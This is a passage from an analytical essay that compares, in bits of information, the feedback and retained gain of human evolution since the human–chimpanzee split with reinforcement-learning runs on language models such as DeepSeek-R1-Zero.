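Batch averaging is the closest counterpart to recombination, but it also uses backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each weight would have changed the probability of the sampled output. Natural selection has no such calculation, so a variant's effect shows up only in differences between organisms with and without it.

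Backpropagation makes little difference in the simple model with G yes-or-no choices, because the calculation only records which choices the attempt made, and a surviving organism carries the same record in its genes. In a real network, billions of weights jointly determine each choice, and backpropagation identifies how each weight contributed. An evolution strategy has to search among all the weights at random. In experiments by Hoy and colleagues, after each stage of training, the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO had, for similar scores.

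The advantage of backpropagation is much clearer when the feedback is richer. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly lower than the 3.58 of a similarly sized model trained by backpropagation. But the largest population needed about 180 times as many processor hours as backpropagation. The two models had different designs, so the comparison is rough.

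With outcome rewards, 30 copies were enough to match GRPO. One plausible reason is that outcome rewards give backpropagation less information to use. It can compute in detail how each weight influenced an attempt, but it still gets only one number for how good the attempt was.

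## Human evolution and a large reinforcement-learning run compared in total bits

MacKay roughly estimated the total bits in human evolution to show how far the feedback from births and deaths exceeds one bit per generation. He assumed 4 million years of separate evolution and 400,000 generations, so our ancestors would have gained 400,000 bits at one bit per generation. He put the raw feedback about who lived and who died over the same period at 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. That total requires two billion births in every generation, each supplying a full bit.

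### Generations and births since the split

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Generation Length* (Allendorf and Ryman, 2026) reports that researchers who measured the ages of wild ape parents got an older date, 7 to 8 million years ago, which agrees better with the fossils.

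They define a generation as the average age of parents when their children are born. It is 27 years for humans (31 for fathers and 23 for mothers) and just under 25 for chimpanzees. These figures give between 204,000 and 325,000 generations since humans and chimpanzees split, and 250,000 is a reasonable round number. *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* uses 350,000, based on a split 7 million years ago and an assumed generation of 20 years. MacKay's 400,000 was not far off, because his split date was too recent and his generations were too short, and the two errors partly cancelled.

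Births are harder to count. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos had an effective population size of 198,000, meaning that it lost genetic variation at the same rate as an idealized population of that size. Hledík and colleagues use 10,000 for humans. The actual number of adults is usually larger than the effective size, because populations grow and shrink and some adults have far more children than others.

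If each couple has four children and two survive to breed, every birth supplies at most one bit. A population of 10,000 then has 20,000 births per generation, which comes to 5 × 10⁹ bits over 250,000 generations. A population of 198,000 gets 10¹¹ bits. Perhaps 100 billion people have ever been born, most of them since farming began, which also puts the raw feedback at roughly 10¹¹ bits. MacKay's total is 8,000 times higher because it requires about a billion adults in every generation, a number humans reached only around 1800.

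### How much information selection could have gained

The limits from earlier in the debate give very different totals for the same 250,000 generations.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Total bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Haldane's pace, one substitution in 300 generations | 0.05 | 12,000 |
| One bit per generation | 1 | 250,000 |
| General bound, population 10,000, cost 0.03 | 600 | 150 million |
| General bound, population 198,000, cost 0.03 | 12,000 | 3 billion |

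The last two rows use the bound of Hledík and colleagues, which multiplies the number of parents drawn by the cost of selection. In their example, a population of 10,000 can gain at most 6 × 10⁸ bits over a million generations. The human lineage has had a quarter as many generations since the split.

They call the cost of 0.03 bits meagre. Truncation selection would reach it by removing the worst 2% of the population each generation. They equate it with a variance in relative fitness of 0.018, but by their own formula for weak selection, 0.03 bits requires a variance of about 0.042, and a variance of 0.018 would yield less than half as many bits.

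Hledík and colleagues think the real gain was probably lower, because some selection was likely strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier adaptation.

### What the genome shows

Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, estimate that tens of millions of mutations separate humans from chimpanzees, and think that only a small fraction contribute much to human traits. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* gives 0.00473 changes per letter on each lineage since the split. In a genome of three billion letters, that is 14 million changes on the human lineage, or 57 per generation. Another 4.6 million or so predate the split, because gene copies already differed within the ancestral population.

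Haldane's pace leaves room for selection to have caused only about 830 of the 14 million. One bit per generation leaves room for more. At 14.3 bits per substitution, Kimura's measure for Haldane's typical starting share, 250,000 bits pay for 17,500 substitutions. That is one in every 800 single-letter changes. If selection caused more than this, the human lineage broke the one-bit limit, at least on Kimura's measure. (Variants that were already common when they became useful would count for fewer bits each.)

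Luo and colleagues identified 1,596 regions that changed unusually fast on the human lineage. Each has at least 29 changes in a stretch of 500 letters, where the average rate would produce two or three. Together the regions cover 1.7 million letters, or 0.05% of the genome, and at that density they contain about 100,000 changes. If selection drove 18% of these changes separately, that 18% would be enough to reach the one-bit limit.

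The evidence about what caused these changes is mixed. The regions mutate faster than usual, which would produce many changes even without selection. But they have changed even more than their mutation rates predict, and an unusually large share of the changes have spread to everyone. Both are signs of past positive selection, and the second remains when the researchers leave out repetitive DNA, where errors in reading the genome are most likely. Several changes in one region may have spread together in a single sweep, which would lower the bit count.

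Species differ by more than single-letter changes. Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome does not line up one-to-one with another ape's, and that these gaps affect 5 to 15 times as many letters as single-letter changes do. Counting two bits for each letter in the gaps would be misleading, because one copying event can duplicate a long stretch of DNA. Much of the sequence in the gaps is also repetitive, and some gaps reflect the limits of the alignment method.

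The single-letter changes give a rough estimate of the retained information, since each holds at most 2 bits. If 1% of the 14 million changes were adaptive, they would hold up to about 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes. At 0.1% the total would be up to 28,000 bits, and at 10% up to 2.8 million. These percentages are assumptions, because the true share is unknown.

The one-bit limit of 250,000 falls in the middle of the range, so the count of changed letters cannot confirm or refute it. The general bound allows 150 million bits for the smaller population. Even if all 14 million changes were adaptive, they would hold 28 million bits, less than a fifth of that. The rest could only be in rearranged DNA, or spread thinly over letters where selection slightly changed the odds.

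### Worden's inference about the human brain

Worden applies the one-bit limit to human intelligence. He estimates that animal brains have been evolving for more than 500 million years, or 100 million generations. If all traits together gained at most one bit per generation, and the brain got a tenth of that, no animal brain contains more than about 10 million bits of evolved design.

The rapid growth of the human brain took about 2 million years, less than 1% of the total time. Worden concludes that human brains have at most a few percent more design than other primates' brains, with more circuits but few new kinds of circuit. He thinks language must have been built mostly from abilities that primates already had.

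Worden's own assumptions give a much smaller share than a few percent. Two million years is about 74,000 generations. (He writes 10,000, which would make each generation 200 years long.) At a tenth of a bit per generation, the brain would have gained 7,400 bits, or 0.07% of 10 million bits.

This percentage doesn't depend on the one-bit limit. If evolution had always been 600 times faster, both the recent gain and the total would be 600 times larger, and their ratio would be the same. But the percentage assumes an ordinary pace of information gain in the human lineage. If the pace was one bit per generation until 2 million years ago and then rose to the 600 bits that the general bound allows, the brain's tenth of the recent gain would be 4.5 million bits. That is nearly half the total Worden allows for the previous 500 million years. There is no sign that this happened, but the general bound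 does not exclude it.

Worden also uses the limit against an account of language by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues. They propose that an operation called merge, which combines words and phrases into larger units without limit, appeared in a single rapid event less than 200,000 years ago. Worden supposes that merge needed 24 bits of new design and that about 2¹³ people were alive who could have had it by chance. The probability that one of them did is then 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. He writes that one can safely dismiss any account that needs an event less likely than one in a billion.

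A chance of one in 2,000 is far higher than one in a billion, and it applies to a single generation. About 7,400 generations have passed in 200,000 years, so if each were an independent draw, the event should happen three or four times on average. The argument works only if merge needed many more than 24 bits, which Worden does not show.

The information that selection added during human evolution could have a large effect even if it amounts to few bits. Morris and colleagues found such an effect in a language model when they trained only 13 of its weights.

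### The total for a reinforcement-learning run

For a run with pass-or-fail rewards, the raw feedback is

total bits = updates × episodes per update × average H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of a grade at pass rate p. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published the settings that give DeepSeek-R1-Zero its 5.3 million episodes, and so at most 5.3 million bits.

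The average H(p) is less certain, because the paper gives pass rates for a test and not for the training questions. On AIME, the pass rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A steady rise between those values would give an average of 0.90 bits per episode. But that figure comes from a pass rate averaged over many questions, and the average H(p) of the individual questions can be lower. If the model always passes half of them and always fails the other half, the overall pass rate is 50% but H(p) is zero for each question.

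Developers can keep the number of bits per grade high by choosing which questions to train on. The method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) skips a question when trial attempts pass more than 75% of the time and postpones it when they pass less than 12.5% of the time. Between those pass rates, a grade carries at least 0.54 bits, and 0.89 on average if the pass rates are evenly spread. For a run without such a filter, 0.5 bits per grade is a cautious guess, which gives R1-Zero a total of 2.7 million bits.

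Guo and colleagues also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A reward that adds two pass-or-fail scores has three possible values, which raises the ceiling to 1.58 bits per episode, or 8.4 million bits for the run. The format score probably added little once the model had learned the format. The finished DeepSeek-R1 also went through later stages, one of which lasted 1,700 updates and would add 870,000 episodes at the same batch size.

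Runs published in 2026 vary widely in their number of attempts. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner for robots on only six rounds of 384 episodes. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a model to use a search tool, with 1,280 attempts in each of 500 steps. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,000 updates of 4,096 attempts each. The runs in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had the largest counts, with 128 attempts at every problem in a batch.

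| Run | Episodes, and most bits at one each | Bits if H(p) averages 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| *AgenticRoboRL* | 2,304 | 1,200 |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 640,000 | 320,000 |
| Sheng and colleagues | 4.1 million | 2.0 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 2.7 million |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, 32 problems per batch | 82 million | 41 million |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, 256 problems per batch | 295 million | 147 million |

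Such totals can be too high because an algorithm may use the same episode more than once. *Knowing When to Ask* reports 40,000 gradient updates on batches of 64, which would suggest 2.6 million episodes, but training used each episode four times, and a grade provides no new information when it is reused.

Many attempts at the same problem also provide overlapping information. If every problem has a single right answer, the limit for the largest run in the table falls from 295 million bits to 16 million, and R1-Zero's falls from 5.3 million to 1.4 million.

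Leading laboratories rarely publish the number of episodes in their largest runs, but assumed token counts and episode lengths give a range. R1-Zero generated roughly 30 billion tokens, and a frontier run might generate between 1 trillion and 100 trillion. Ord considers episodes of 10,000 tokens for a mathematics problem and up to a million for long tasks. At those lengths, a frontier run would have between 1 million and 10 billion episodes, which would yield 500,000 to 5 billion bits at half a bit each. With 10 trillion tokens and 100,000 per episode, the total would be 50 million bits. The bottom of the range is below R1-Zero's total, despite assuming about 30 times as many tokens, because each episode is so much longer.

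*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, gives some support to the middle of this range. It samples 4,096 to 8,192 responses per step, so a run would need 12,000 to 24,000 steps to reach 100 million episodes.

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3, which according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) has 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At Ord's 3 bits per token, that text supplied 4.4 × 10¹³ bits, about 16 million times the 2.7 million from R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The model cannot have kept them all, because at the 2 bits per weight that Thinking Machines uses, its weights can store only about 1.3 × 10¹² bits, or 0.09 bits per training token.

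### What a run keeps

Nobody has measured how much information R1-Zero retained. At the rate Tan and colleagues measured for addition, about a thousandth of a bit per attempt, it would have retained about 6,000 bits from 5.3 million attempts. That rate doesn't include general skill, which R1-Zero's run was meant to develop, so the figure could be much too low.

Sheng and colleagues saved all 4.1 million attempts from a reinforcement-learning run on a model with 1.7 billion weights. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate only the last batch of 4,096 attempts, both right and wrong, with no grades. On mathematics tests and a set of logic puzzles, the copy came within one percentage point of the fully trained model on average. On the logic puzzles, the gap shrank from 71.9 points to 0.9, and imitating all the saved attempts reduced it only slightly further, to 0.3.

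When a copy is trained to imitate the whole archive, its scores depend on the order of the attempts. In the original order, its scores followed those of the first run almost step by step. In reverse order, accuracy on one mathematics test rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as training reached the earliest and weakest attempts.

Similarly, a breeder could re-establish a species from its latest generation without any record of which ancestors died, because the living genomes contain what selection has retained.

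Each answer is a long text that can contain a lot of information about the model that produced it, so the result does not show that the retained information is 4,096 bits. One batch is also not always enough, since a smaller model with 360 million weights needed the last 50 to get within a point of the original.

Repeating the original updates with the saved grades worked badly, and in one test accuracy fell to almost zero by update 100. Subtracting the average reward appears to be the cause. This is harmless while a model learns from its own fresh attempts, but once the copy differs slightly from the original, it pushes the two further apart.

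### Three kinds of count side by side

To compare upper bounds, we can use as R1-Zero's baseline the same run with grades decided by a fair coin toss, which corresponds to evolution without selection. With a reliable grader, the attempt determines the grade, and a certain grade differs from a fair coin toss by exactly 1 bit. The chain rule used to bound populations then implies that the trained weights can differ from the baseline by at most 1 bit per episode, or 5.3 million bits over the whole run. This bound applies to the shift in the model, which can be larger than the information in the feedback.

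| Kind of count | Human lineage since the split | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Evolution ÷ training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw feedback | 10¹¹ | 2.7 million | 37,000 |
| Upper bound on gain | 150 million to 3 billion | 5.3 million | 28 to 560 |
| Retained | 28,000 to 2.8 million | about 6,000 by extrapolation, at most 2.7 million | unknown |

The human lineage received far more raw feedback than R1-Zero, and a tenfold error in either total would not change that. It probably also received more than any frontier run within the assumed range, though only 20 times as much as a run at the top of that range. Pretraining supplied about 440 times as much as the births and deaths did, and a tenfold error would not reverse that comparison either. With MacKay's original figure of 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, however, evolution would have supplied 18 times as much as pretraining.

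The order of the upper bounds is less certain. Evolution's bound would still be higher than R1-Zero's after one tenfold error, but at the low end, two such errors would reverse the order. A frontier run with 10 billion episodes would have a higher bound than the human lineage.

Switching to one bit per generation reverses the result. Evolution's total over 6 million years is then 250,000 bits, and R1-Zero's 5.3 million is 21 times as large. But evolution's total is the shift in a single genome, while R1-Zero's is an upper bound on everything the grades could do to the model, so the ratio doesn't show that the model learned more than our ancestors did. The proper match for one genome is one set of answers. If R1-Zero's pass rate rose as much on its roughly 208,000 training questions as it did on AIME, each answer shifted by at least 1.4 bits, for a total of about 290,000. The two processes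 are then about level, and a tenfold error in either direction would decide which is ahead.

Current estimates are too uncertain to show whether human evolution or R1-Zero's training retained more bits. The estimate for evolution spans a factor of 100 because nobody knows what share of the genetic changes was adaptive, and the estimate for R1-Zero is extrapolated from a small model doing arithmetic. Better data on either could show that evolution retained hundreds of times more bits than training, or that training retained more.
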